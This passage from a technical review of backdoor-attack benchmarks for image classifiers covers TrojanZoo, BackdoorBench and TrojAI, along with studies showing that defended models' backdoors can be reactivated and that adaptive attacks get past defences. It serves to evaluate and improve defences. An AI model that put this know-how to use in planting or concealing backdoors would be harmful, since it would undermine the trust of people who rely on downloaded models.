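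The RIR does not have this flaw. Robust accuracy starts at 0, because every triggered image is classified as the target class. Of the 9,000 triggered test images, 1,000 are trucks, so the program's robust accuracy is 11.1%. Its RIR is (0.111 − 0.8365 + 1)/2, or about 0.14, far below the 0.5 that a defence scores for doing nothing.

The RIR also distinguishes a defence that restores the true labels of triggered images from one that assigns those images to other wrong classes. If the ASR falls from 100% to 0%, clean accuracy stays the same and every triggered image gets a label that is neither its true class nor the attacker's target, the DER is a perfect 1 but the RIR is 0.5.

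The RIR also has weaknesses. A robust accuracy of 80% gives the same RIR whether the other 20% of triggered images are classified as the attacker's class or as harmless wrong ones. The highest possible score also depends on the classifier. Robust accuracy can hardly exceed clean accuracy, so if it starts at 0, the RIR can reach only about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues list the DER, but not the RIR, among the metrics for their full set of evaluations.

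A defender in the field could not calculate either score, because both require triggered images and the defender does not know the trigger. Clean accuracy is the only one of these numbers the defender can check, so a defence will look better in a benchmark than in use if the researcher chose its settings by looking at the ASR.

### Suppressed or removed

A low attack success rate (ASR) shows that the original trigger no longer works, so the defence has at least *suppressed* the backdoor. It has *removed* the backdoor only if nothing of it remains in the model, so that further training or a slightly different trigger can't restore the backdoor behaviour more easily than they could create it in a model that never had it.

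Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used BackdoorBench's code to test whether part of a backdoor survives a defence. They planted backdoors with the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC attacks, applied five published defences, and then briefly trained each repaired model on mostly clean images and a few with the trigger. A clean model barely learns a backdoor from so few examples, so a quick return of the backdoor indicates that part of it had survived.

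The study's two controls were a model that had never had a backdoor and a model repaired by *exact purification*, which fine-tunes the backdoored model on images with the real trigger and correct labels. Exact purification is impractical because the defender would have to know the trigger, but it shows what a thorough repair looks like. The table gives averages over the four attacks for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning ratio of 5%. Before any defence, the average ASR was 99.1%. The DERs are calculated from the study's clean accuracy and ASR figures.

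| Defence | How it works | DER | ASR after the defence | ASR after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | Removes neurons that are sensitive to small weight changes | 0.98 | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | Trains the model to resist misleading image changes | 0.97 | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes while perturbing the weights | 0.97 | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | Resets the final layer, then fine-tunes | 0.99 | 0.7% | 93.9% |
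| BTI-DBF | Reconstructs the trigger and trains on it with correct labels | 0.98 | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Exact purification | Trains on the real trigger with correct labels | 0.98 | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Never backdoored | – | – | 0.7% | 2.7% |

The DER does not capture the difference between these defences. FST scores highest, slightly above exact purification, even though FST's backdoor came back almost completely and exact purification's did not.

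Backdoors did not always return so fully. On a larger network, ResNet-50, the ASR of BadNets after I-BAU rose only to 17.94%. The test also works only if the number of triggered images falls within a narrow range. With too many, even a clean model starts to learn the backdoor, so Min and colleagues chose the number separately for each attack. With Blended, the clean model's ASR already rose from 0.90% to 8.12%, though this is still far below the 54.93% to 100% that the five defended models reached.

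To find out why exact purification held, they mixed the weights of the backdoored model, *W*₀, with those of the repaired model, *W*₁, in varying proportions:

$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

The mixed model is the repaired model at *t* = 1 and the backdoored one at *t* = 0. For the published defences, the ASR exceeded 20% by the time the backdoored model's weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. With exact purification, the ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues infer that ordinary defences stop as soon as the ASR is low, at a point from which the backdoor is still easy to reach.

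Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), is meant to move the model further from the backdoored one. At each step it calculates the weight update at a point part of the way back towards the backdoored model, using triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed. In the same test on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 2.2% after PAM and 4.6% after further training, and PAM lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by about 5 points, and the ASR rose from 1.6% to 7.5% after further training.

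An outside attacker usually cannot train a repaired model further, because that requires control over its weights. The threat is realistic mainly when a user adapts the model with new data that the attacker has had access to. Min and colleagues therefore also tried adding a small change to each triggered image without altering the repaired model. This raised the ASR by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. The attacker still needs a retrained copy of the repaired model to work out the changes. When the changes were worked out on a model with a different defence, the average ASR was 32.1%.

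### When a clean model also fails

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, likewise did not change the model's weights, but looked for one small change to the trigger that works on all images. Zhu and Wu had also worked on FT-SAM and BackdoorBench, so the study partly tests their own methods. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, six defences reduced the average ASR from 98.3% to 17.0%. The altered trigger raised it to 93.9% for an attacker who can see the model's weights (white-box) and to 59.9% for one who can only send the model images and read its scores (black-box). For FT-SAM, the average rose from 4.35% to 95.97% (white-box) and 75.10% (black-box).

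Small image changes can fool almost any classifier, with or without a backdoor, so these figures need a comparison with clean models, which Zhu and colleagues provide.

| Network and dataset | White-box: never backdoored | White-box: defended | Black-box: never backdoored | Black-box: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |
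| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |

For the main CIFAR-10 setup, a leftover backdoor accounts for at most 9 points of the white-box result and 3 of the black-box result. The rest is ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples. The Tiny ImageNet results, with gaps of 31 and 27 points, are much better evidence that some of the backdoor remains. Min and colleagues' further-training test is more convincing overall, because it hardly affected their clean models.

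Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the models. Their *backdoor existence coefficient* compares how the neurons most affected by the trigger respond to triggered images in three models: the backdoored one (A), the defended one (D) and a clean one (C). If *S* is the similarity between two models' responses in a given layer, the coefficient is the average over *N* layers of D's position between C and A:

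$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

The coefficient is 0 when the defended model responds like the clean one and 1 when it responds like the backdoored one. FST scored notably high even though its average ASR was only 2.40%. For most attacks, higher values went with more successful re-activation. However, the coefficient does not reliably predict what further training will do. I-BAU had a relatively low value, yet its backdoor returned almost completely in tests by Min and colleagues.

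### TrojanZoo's wider set of metrics

Pang and colleagues argued in 2020 that ASR and clean accuracy were too coarse. Several of TrojanZoo's own metrics are versions of these two, others measure running time or how well a program detects triggered images and backdoored models, and the rest add something new.

| Metric | Used for | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Trojan misclassification confidence | Attacks and defences | The model's average confidence in the target class when the attack succeeds |
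| Clean classification confidence | Attacks and defences | The model's average confidence in the true class of clean images |
| Efficacy-specificity AUC | Attacks | How much clean accuracy the attacker gives up for a higher ASR, as the area under a curve |
| Neuron-separation ratio | Attacks | How far triggered and clean images activate different neurons |
| Mask L1 norm | Defences | The size of the trigger that a defence reconstructs |
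| Mask Jaccard similarity | Defences | The overlap between the reconstructed trigger and the real one |

Confidence measures how strongly the model predicts the attacker's label in the cases that a defence misses. Pang and colleagues tested two defences against Reflection Backdoor, an attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. Manifold Projection, which passes each image through an auto-encoder to remove unnatural details, lowered the ASR by 78.6 points, but the attacks that still succeeded had a confidence of 1.0. Fine-Pruning lowered the ASR by 89.1 points and the confidence to 0.73. A user who rejects uncertain predictions could therefore catch some of the attacks that got past Fine-Pruning, but none that got past Manifold Projection.

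TrojanZoo also measures what a defence does to a model that had no backdoor. The DER doesn't cover this because it is calculated from a model that has been successfully attacked. Manifold Projection and adversarial retraining each lowered the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 model by about 11 points, while Fine-Pruning lowered it by 0.1. Someone who applies a defence to every downloaded model will lose this accuracy mostly on clean ones.

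The two trigger metrics measure whether a defence has found the right pattern. Against IMC, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a trigger of size 8.63, close to the nine pixels of the real trigger in these tests, but the overlap between the two was only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap matters for any defence that repairs a model with a reconstructed trigger. Min and colleagues attribute the backdoor's return after BTI-DBF to imprecise reconstruction, because it did not return when the same kind of training used the real trigger.

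The neuron-separation ratio comes closest to measuring removal. The tester lists the neurons near the model's output that respond most strongly to clean images, *N*_c, and those that respond most strongly to triggered images, *N*_t, and compares the lists:

$$\text{NSR}=1-\frac{|N_t\cap N_c|}{|N_t\cup N_c|}$$

A ratio of 0 means that the same neurons respond to both. Pang and colleagues measured 0.03 for a clean model and between 0.54 and 0.65 for models with six different backdoors. Fine-Pruning lowered the backdoored models' ratios to between 0.18 and 0.38, still well above the clean model's. The ratio remained highest for Latent Backdoor and IMC, the two attacks whose ASR Fine-Pruning also reduced least, by 27.6 and 26.9 points.

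## Every attack against every defence: TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench

A metric can rank two defences only if someone has run both on the same backdoored models. Researchers who publish a defence usually test it against a few attacks of their own choice, which leaves other attack-defence pairs untested. When Pang and colleagues wrote the TrojanZoo paper, for example, nobody knew whether STRIP could stop Adversarial Backdoor Embedding, a newer attack. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench fill such gaps with a grid that has attacks as rows and defences as columns.

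Shared code makes it practical to test every attack against every defence. If each attack had its own output format, someone would have to adapt each defence to each attack separately, which is 72 adaptations for 8 attacks and 9 defences. With a common format, 17 programs are enough, one for each attack and defence, and a new defence can be tested against all 8 attacks without further adaptation.

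TrojanZoo, first released as a preprint in 2020, assumes a user who downloads a pre-trained network, adds a new final layer and may train the whole network further. This user never has the poisoned training set, so TrojanZoo leaves out defences that need it. Of its 14 defences, three alter each incoming image to disrupt a possible trigger, four filter out suspicious images, two repair the model and five inspect it for a backdoor. BackdoorBench, presented in 2022 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, covers users with a suspect dataset as well as those with a suspect model.

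The two benchmarks also control for different variables. In TrojanZoo's main attack tests, all attacks have the same trigger size and transparency, and none may lower the model's clean accuracy by more than 3 points. BackdoorBench uses the same poisoning ratio for all attacks but keeps each attack's own trigger, however visible. The Input-aware trigger is often easy to see because nothing in the attack limits how visible it is.

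The effect on one attack is large. Both benchmarks include an attack from the 2017 paper that introduced Blended. BackdoorBench's version lays a faint picture over the whole image and is one of the hardest attacks to remove. TrojanZoo's version puts a small patch at a random position, and with a faint 3 × 3 patch on CIFAR-10 its ASR is only 11.5%, about what guessing would give.

### One pair from start to finish

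To fill one cell, for example, BackdoorBench tests the BadNets attack from the first section against plain fine-tuning as the defence. The test uses CIFAR-10, a 5% poisoning ratio and PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18.

1. The input module loads the clean images and an untrained network.
2. The attack module adds the white square and the false label to 2,500 randomly chosen training images and prepares triggered test images. Someone who adds a new attack of this type only has to write the function that turns a clean image into a triggered one.
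3. Training on the poisoned set produces the backdoored model.
4. The defence module takes the backdoored model and 2,500 clean images, and trains the model further on them. A defence such as ABL would start from the poisoned training set instead and train its own model.
5. The evaluation module calculates clean accuracy, ASR, robust accuracy and, in the extended edition, the DER and RIR.
6. The scores go onto a public leaderboard.
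7. On the project's website, a visitor selects the dataset, network, attack, defence and ratio, and downloads the poisoned images and the model's saved weights (a *checkpoint*).

A researcher with a new defence can use the checkpoint to start at step 4, with the same models that produced the published scores, and doesn't need to run any attacks. The first edition's code also lets researchers run an attack alone, a defence alone, or the two in sequence.

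It is unclear whether training in step 3 includes augmentation. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that they trained all models without it, but in the extended edition they suggest that augmentation slows down the learning of the small BadNets patch. Another of their results also suggests that they used augmentation. On CIFAR-10, a model that has learned the patch in the top left corner also responds to it in the top right corner, but not in the bottom corners. Random left-right flips during training would produce this pattern. Whether training includes augmentation matters because Schwarzschild and colleagues found that attack success can depend heavily on it.

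Pairing every attack with every defence also produces combinations that could not occur in practice. In WaNet the attacker controls the training, but ABL works only if the defender controls it. A score for this pair can at most show how well ABL works against WaNet's poisoned images without WaNet's training procedure. The Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data, which helped develop BackdoorBench, describes the benchmark's threat model as realistic and its settings as unified. That description fits attacks that only tamper with data much better than it fits WaNet.

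### What the run counts include

The first edition's total comes from 8 attacks, 9 defences plus the case without a defence, 5 poisoning ratios, 5 network architectures and 4 datasets:

$$8\times(9+1)\times5\times5\times4=8{,}000$$

Of these, 800 are attacks without a defence, so the grid has 7,200 attack-defence pairs in the strict sense.

The number is probably the size of the full grid rather than a count of finished runs, and Wu and colleagues write "up to 8,000" in one place. Two of the eight attacks, LC and SIG, are clean-label, so their poisoning ratio cannot exceed the target class's share of the images, which is 1% on CIFAR-100 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. This rules out ratios of 5% and 10% on CIFAR-100 and of 1%, 5% and 10% on Tiny ImageNet. At least 500 of the 8,000 runs therefore cannot have had the stated ratio (2 attacks × 5 combinations of dataset and ratio × 10 defence settings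 × 5 architectures).

The extended edition has 12 attacks and 16 defences, with 5 ratios, 4 architectures and 4 datasets. A full grid would have 15,360 pairs, or 16,320 runs if it included each attack without a defence. Wu and colleagues report 11,492 and do not explain the difference in their main text.

Some of the 3,868 missing pairs may have a technical explanation. Three of the defences (ANP, EP and BNP) need batch normalisation layers, which two of the four architectures, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, do not have. That would remove 1,440 pairs, and the impossible clean-label ratios on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet would remove another 580, for a total of 2,020. But 11,492 is also exactly 676 × 17, which would fit 676 backdoored models that were each tested with all 16 defences and once without any. In that case, whole attack settings are missing instead of individual defences. Anyone who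 averages a defence's scores over the leaderboard should first check which cells exist, because a defence with no score in the hard cells will look better than it is.

In a January 2024 draft, Wu and colleagues counted 16 attacks and 27 defences in the code. In the July 2024 version, they count 20 and 32 but report the same number of evaluations, 11,492. These evaluations cover 12 of the 20 attacks and half of the defences. The attacks left out include Adap-Blend and BELT, both designed to get past existing defences.

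TrojanZoo's grid is much smaller. In the main setting, Pang and colleagues tested 12 of their 14 defences against 8 attacks, for a total of 96 pairs. However, each score is the average of ten models, whereas most BackdoorBench scores come from one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the ASR often varies widely when they repeat an attack with a different random choice of poisoned images. In 2022 they repeated their tests of different poisoning ratios several times and found similar trends, which supports the general patterns in their results more than the ranking of two defences with close scores.

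### What makes an attack strong in TrojanZoo

An attacker wants a high ASR, a trigger that people will not notice, and a backdoor that survives when the user adapts the model. Pang and colleagues found that these goals often conflict.

Faint triggers work less well on larger images. On CIFAR-10, BadNets with a faint 3 × 3 patch had an ASR of 72.4%. On a ten-class version of ImageNet, where images are seven times as wide, even an equally faint 7 × 7 patch reached only 11.4%. An opaque 3 × 3 patch reached 90.0%. IMC was the only attack that still worked with the faint patch, at 96.6%.

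The next table gives ASRs, in per cent, before and after a user adapted the model. The first two columns of figures are for CIFAR-10, where the user trained the whole network further. The last two are for models trained on the ten-class ImageNet, which the user adapted to CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, original model | CIFAR-10, after further training | ImageNet, original model | ImageNet model adapted to CIFAR-10 |
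|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4 | 30.4 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
| TrojanNN | 91.5 | 27.1 | 95.2 | 26.9 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 79.2 | 12.4 | 94.6 | 11.0 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 10.0 |
| IMC | 100.0 | 88.7 | 98.4 | 14.3 |

Latent Backdoor is designed to survive further training, and it does when the dataset stays the same, but it does no better than guessing when the dataset changes. Pang and colleagues suggest that strong attacks fit their trigger too closely to the original data, and conclude that weaker attacks transfer better between datasets. The table supports that conclusion only for BadNets. Reflection Backdoor is also weaker than Latent Backdoor and IMC on the original data, but it hardly transfers.

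Trigger size mattered less than transparency. Enlarging the patch from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels raised the ASR of most attacks by less than 10 points. Pang and colleagues then tried a single opaque pixel and reported that it is often enough for an ASR above 95%. IMC reached 99.7%, but Adversarial Backdoor Embedding reached only 90.0% and Reflection Backdoor 77.7%. These tests also allowed a larger loss of clean accuracy, up to 5 points. Still, one pixel is less than 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, so a defender would have trouble spotting the trigger by eye.

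The ASR of BadNets rose from 72.4% to 97.6% when Pang and colleagues scattered the trigger's nine pixels at random instead of arranging them in a square. Tests with the benchmark's usual square patch may therefore understate how well simple attacks can work, at least when the trigger is faint.

Some of the differences come from the training code. BadNets reached 59.3% when poisoned and clean images were shuffled together in one dataset. When the code put both clean and triggered images in every training batch, BadNets reached 72.4%, and Reflection Backdoor rose from 46.2% to 79.2%. An attacker who can only tamper with the data can't control the batches. TrojanZoo's usual BadNets score of 72.4% therefore assumes an attacker who controls training, while BackdoorBench's version of BadNets uses the same white square but assumes an attacker who only supplies data.

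### Which defences stop which attacks in TrojanZoo

TrojanZoo uses different metrics for different defences, because some repair a model and others only detect attacks. The table has one or two examples from three of TrojanZoo's four groups of defences. For Fine-Pruning and adversarial retraining, the figure is the fall in ASR in percentage points. For STRIP, it is the share of triggered images the defence catches when it wrongly flags 5% of clean images. For Neural Cleanse and ABS (a detector that looks for neurons with an abnormally strong effect on one class), it is an anomaly index, where a value above 2 marks the target class as suspicious.

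| Attack | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial retraining | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 82.9 | 83.2 | 7% | 3.08 | 3.02 |
| TrojanNN | 86.5 | 89.6 | 13% | 2.69 | 4.16 |
| Reflection Backdoor | 89.1 | 89.8 | 34% | 2.48 | 4.10 |
| Targeted Backdoor (the random-position patch from 2017) | 38.0 | 86.2 | 27% | 2.44 | 15.55 |
| Latent Backdoor | 27.6 | 90.1 | 91% | 2.12 | 2.88 |
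| Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor | 100.0 | 100.0 | 10% | 0.04 | – |
| Adversarial Backdoor Embedding | 84.5 | 85.3 | 7% | 2.67 | 8.45 |
| IMC | 26.9 | 89.7 | 99% | 1.66 | 3.15 |

No attack is the hardest for every defence. IMC gets past Neural Cleanse and resists Fine-Pruning, but STRIP catches almost all of its triggered images because the trigger is so strong that it still determines the prediction when STRIP blends the image with a clean one. Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning work well against BadNets, but STRIP catches only 7% of its triggered images, hardly more than the 5% of clean images it flags by mistake. If Pang and colleagues had tested STRIP only on IMC and Latent Backdoor, it would have looked close to perfect.

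Adversarial retraining, which trains the model on images altered to fool it, is the only one of the five that works well against every attack, but it also greatly reduces clean accuracy, as described in the previous section. Two other detectors, DeepInspect and NeuronInspect, did not reach an anomaly index of 2 on any of the eight attacks.

Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor adds a small separate module that detects the trigger and overrides the network's prediction. Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor completely because the original network is intact. However, a user could notice the module by comparing the model's structure with its published specification, and the module's rule is so rigid that slight changes to the image or the model tend to stop it working.

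### Attacks that know the defence

The table's scores are for attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Pang and colleagues also tested an adaptive version of IMC against one defence from each of the four groups.

Against STRIP, the attacker adds correctly labelled images with a fainter trigger to the training data, so the model learns to respond only to the full trigger. When STRIP blends a triggered image with clean images, the trigger fades and the backdoor doesn't activate, so the predictions vary as they would for a clean image. Against adversarial retraining, the attacker trains the backdoored model adversarially in advance, so the defender's retraining changes little. Against Manifold Projection, the attacker trains a similar auto-encoder and fits the trigger to its output. Against ABS, the attacker adds the detector's search criterion to the training objective as a penalty.

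All four adaptations worked. With a 6 × 6 trigger, the adaptive attack raised the ASR against Manifold Projection by 80% and cut STRIP's detection rate by more than 85 percentage points. Pang and colleagues conclude that most individual defences are vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they showed this for only 4 of 14 defences and one attack, and the attacker controlled the training in every case. An attacker who can only insert images into a dataset could not, for example, add ABS's criterion to the training objective. Still, the four defences each take a different approach, and the adaptations needed little more than a description of how the defence works. A high score against a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work once attackers know about it.

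The paper is less convincing about a possible remedy. Its abstract says that explaining a model's decisions significantly improves the robustness of defences, but the evidence is a comparison of heat maps of the image regions that drive a prediction. In a backdoored model, the target-class maps for a clean image and its triggered copy differed by 8.52% on average, compared with 0.12% in a clean model. Pang and colleagues did not build a defence from this large difference or test whether an attacker could hide it.

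### Easy and hard attacks in BackdoorBench

Wu and colleagues compare their 12 attacks and 16 defences mainly by DER, using PreAct-ResNet18 and a 5% poisoning ratio. BadNets gets high DERs with most defences, meaning they remove it without much damage to the model. Blended, which is just as old, gets low DERs on all four datasets. Testing a defence only against BadNets, the most familiar attack, is therefore one of the easiest tests in the benchmark.

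It is still unclear why Blended is so hard to remove. In the January 2024 draft, Wu and colleagues suggested that its fixed pattern might be part of the reason, and that the attack gives up some stealth for strength. BadNets also has a fixed pattern, though, so a more likely cause is that Blended's pattern covers the whole image. The network may therefore spread its response to the pattern over many of the neurons it also uses for ordinary images. No experiment in the benchmark tests this directly.

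Most defences get much lower DERs on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. In the draft, Wu and colleagues single out ANP, which does very well on the other three datasets but far worse on Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that researchers should test defences on larger images, but image size may not be the cause. They list CIFAR-100 images as 64 × 64 pixels. If that is right, the two datasets have the same resolution and differ in the number of classes and the difficulty of the task.

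The choice of network also changes the results. In the first edition, Wu and colleagues could not plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3 with BadNets, LC, SSBA or WaNet. The network was badly trained, reaching only 64.69% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.90% for PreAct-ResNet18. The attacks may therefore have failed because the network had trouble learning in general, not because its architecture is unusually safe. Wu and colleagues had used one basic training recipe for all five networks to keep the comparison fair, and it evidently suited some much better than others.

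Results from both benchmarks suggest that networks with shortcuts between layers are easier to backdoor. Pang and colleagues rank ResNet as the most vulnerable, followed by DenseNet and then VGG, which has no such shortcuts. In the extended BackdoorBench, three attacks with varying or distorted triggers (SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack) were generally weaker on VGG19. Wu and colleagues propose that the shortcuts carry the trigger's signal forward and amplify it. BadNets was an exception and was especially strong on VGG19.

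### When more poison gives a weaker attack

Without a defence, a higher poisoning ratio usually means a higher ASR. Wu and colleagues tested whether this still holds after a defence is applied, with poisoning ratios from 0.1% to 10% on CIFAR-10.

Poisoning more of the training data mostly strengthens an attack against defences that try to filter out poisoned images, such as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, because more of those images slip through. Plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse all train the model further on clean images. Against these defences, the attack success rate first rises with the poisoning ratio and then drops sharply, so poisoning 10% of the data can produce a weaker backdoor than poisoning 5%.

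Wu and colleagues attribute this to how well the model already fits clean images. Training changes a network's weights in response to its errors, so if the model already classifies nearly all the fine-tuning images correctly, fine-tuning changes little and the backdoor survives. A model trained on many poisoned images fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning corrects more errors, changes the weights more and disrupts the backdoor.

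Their evidence comes from the LC attack. Before the defence, the model with 5% poison classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, and the model with 10% poison classified 92% correctly. Fine-tuning then changed the neurons' responses to triggered images much more in the 10% model than in the 5% model.

These results fit the explanation, but LC is a poor attack for testing it. LC is a clean-label attack, so it alters only images of the target class, and poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 means altering all of them. The model therefore never saw an unaltered image of that class during training. About a tenth of the fine-tuning images belong to the class, so if the model got most of them wrong, this alone could lower its accuracy from 99% to 92%. Fine-tuning would then weaken the backdoor for a different reason, because it would show the model its first target-class images without a trigger.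 This could not happen with BadNets or Blended, which at 10% still leave about nine tenths of each class unaltered.

The drop in ASR is better supported than the explanation, since it appears with several defences. One could test the explanation by measuring accuracy on the fine-tuning images for BadNets and Blended as well. Another test would be to keep the poisoning ratio at 5% and stop the original training early, so that the model fits its clean images less well. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning should then remove more of the backdoor. In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that they believed poor fit was the reason. In the extended edition they call it one possible reason, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

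ABL also does better at high poisoning ratios. With LC at 5%, the 500 images it set aside for unlearning were all clean, so unlearning them could not remove the backdoor. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned. Here too, the 10% case has no unaltered target-class images, so the contrast may be less extreme for other attacks.

To find out why networks tend to learn poisoned images faster than clean ones, as ABL assumes, Wu and colleagues looked at the *gradient*, which gives the direction and size of the weight change that each training image calls for. For a single weight with gradient *g*, they calculated a signal-to-noise ratio over the training images:

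$$\text{GSNR}=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2}{\operatorname{Var}[g]}$$

A high ratio means that most images push the weight in the same direction. In their tests with the Blended attack, the ratio was much higher for poisoned images than for clean ones, especially early in training. Poisoned images all pull towards one class, rather than towards ten as clean images do.

BadNets was an exception. The model's error fell more slowly on BadNets' poisoned images than on clean ones, although the backdoor eventually worked well. ABL's assumption that error falls faster on poisoned images therefore fails in some cases for the oldest attack in the grid.

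These results mean that an attacker's best poisoning ratio depends on the defence they expect, and that a benchmark's ranking of defences at 5% may not hold at 1% or 10%. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that poison very few images, and defences against them, as open problems.

### Default settings and excluded methods

Each score in the grid measures a defence at one choice of settings. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting per defence on CIFAR-10, against BadNets and Blended at a 5% poisoning rate. ABL and I-BAU gave similar results across the range. ANP, EP and CLP, which all remove neurons, depended heavily on the threshold that sets how many. NAD has a weight that controls how closely the repaired model must imitate its teacher. Clean accuracy collapses if the weight is too high, and the Blended backdoor remains if it is too low.

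In the first edition, Wu and colleagues fixed ANP's threshold at 0.2 for all runs, as its inventors recommend. With SIG, this removed 328 neurons at a ratio of 5% and 466 at 10%. A fixed default prevents researchers from tuning a defence to the attack, which a real defender could not do. But if a default that works on CIFAR-10 is wrong for Tiny ImageNet, the defence will look weak in the grid because of a bad setting. This could explain ANP's sharp fall on Tiny ImageNet. A fairer test would tune each defence using only clean images, as a real defender can.

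Attacks have the same problem. LC's ASR drops sharply when the strength of its visible pattern falls below 0.2 on a scale up to 1. WaNet works only if its warping grid is large enough, whatever its other main setting. A benchmark that runs each attack at its default strength therefore compares the inventors' choices about visibility as well as their methods.

Wu and colleagues also decide which methods enter the benchmark. They include classic methods and recent ones from leading conferences and journals, provided that others can easily implement and reproduce them. They exclude methods with many steps that depend on third-party algorithms or rules of thumb, because these have too many settings or give different results on each run.

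This rule is sensible for defences, because a defence that works only for its inventors is of little use to anyone else. It is harder to justify for attacks, because an attacker can try a complicated, unreliable method twenty times and release the one model in which it worked. The grid probably leaves out some attacks of this kind, so its averages do not reflect them. The rule also makes the field look more orderly than it is. If a large share of published methods failed the test, that would be an important finding about backdoor research, but Wu and colleagues do not say how many they rejected.

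### Other toolkits and the state of BackdoorBench in 2026

Other collections of code overlap with the two benchmarks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that began at IBM, mainly covers adversarial examples. Pang and colleagues counted three backdoor attacks and three defences in it. BackdoorBox and Backdoor Toolbox are dedicated to backdoor attacks and defences, but neither has a public grid of results on the scale of BackdoorBench's. They are useful for building a new method, but researchers have to run any comparisons with older ones themselves. TrojAI has many more ready-made models than TrojanZoo, but it hides the attacks used to make them, so it cannot show which attack a defence fails against.

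TrojanZoo builds each method as a class that inherits functions from more general classes. This avoids repetition, but a newcomer has to trace a function through several files. The 2022 version of BackdoorBench used plain functions called one after another. The extended edition moved its methods into classes too, but with fewer layers than TrojanZoo.

Wu and colleagues published the journal version in August 2025, and it gives a different website address from the July 2024 preprint. The Shenzhen institute describes the benchmark as continuously updated and invites outside researchers to contribute attacks and defences. But the workshop paper *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026) still builds its experiments on version 1 of BackdoorBench.

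The version matters when comparing results. Between the two versions, Wu and colleagues dropped EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large and DenseNet-161, added ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16, and switched from a VGG-19 without batch normalisation to one with it. Only PreAct-ResNet18 appears unchanged in both, and even its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 93.90% to 93.65%. A new defence tested with one version's code should be compared with scores from that version or, better, with a fresh run of the older defences on the same models.

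## Finding backdoored models in a hidden test set: TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge

TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench mostly test defences on models that the tester has backdoored. Someone who downloads a model must first find out whether it has a backdoor. A detector takes the trained model, often with a few clean images, and outputs the probability that the model contains a backdoor. The user has no images containing the trigger and usually no training data.

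Testing a detector takes many more models than measuring an attack success rate, which takes only one backdoored model and a few thousand triggered images. A detector gives only one answer per model, so the tester needs hundreds of backdoored models to estimate how often it misses a backdoor and hundreds of clean ones to estimate how often it raises a false alarm.

Training the models for such a test takes a lot of computing time. TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) that began in 2020, produced 19,264 models for its tests, including 6,790 image classifiers. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), puts the training time of a simple model, such as an image classifier, at 5 to 10 hours on an A100 graphics processor. At that rate, training all the image classifiers on a single A100 would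 take four to eight years.

### From public training models to a sequestered test

TrojAI assumes that an organisation has bought or downloaded a model and wants to check it with an automatic tool. IARPA funded several research teams to build such tools, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them. Outside teams could enter as well. A detection round works like this:

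1. The test team trains a set of models, about half of them with backdoors, and splits them into training, test and holdout models.
2. It publishes the training models, and entrants use them to build their detectors.
3. An entrant packs the detector into a container, a single file with the program and all the software it needs, and shares the file with NIST through Google Drive.
4. NIST's server looks for new files about every ten minutes. Entrants can first try their container on a few public models to see whether it runs.
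5. For the real test, the server copies the container to a virtual machine with its own graphics processor and no network access, and runs it on the test models.
6. The server calculates the scores and posts them on a public leaderboard. The entrant also gets the logs and can submit again roughly 12 hours later.
7. NIST runs some detectors on the holdout models too, in case entrants have tuned them to the test models through repeated submissions.

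The test set is sequestered, meaning the models never leave NIST's machines. Reese and colleagues decided against sending them to the entrants and asking for answers because people could then examine the models by hand, and the programme was meant to measure automatic detection.

The arrangement also made entering harder, because a container has to run unattended on someone else's computer and research code often needs its author nearby to fix problems. For the official results, the container also had to be able to retrain itself on a new set of models.

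### Traffic signs and coloured polygons

TrojAI began with image classification and later moved to text, object detection, cybersecurity and other tasks. It held five detection rounds for image classifiers and one for repairing them.

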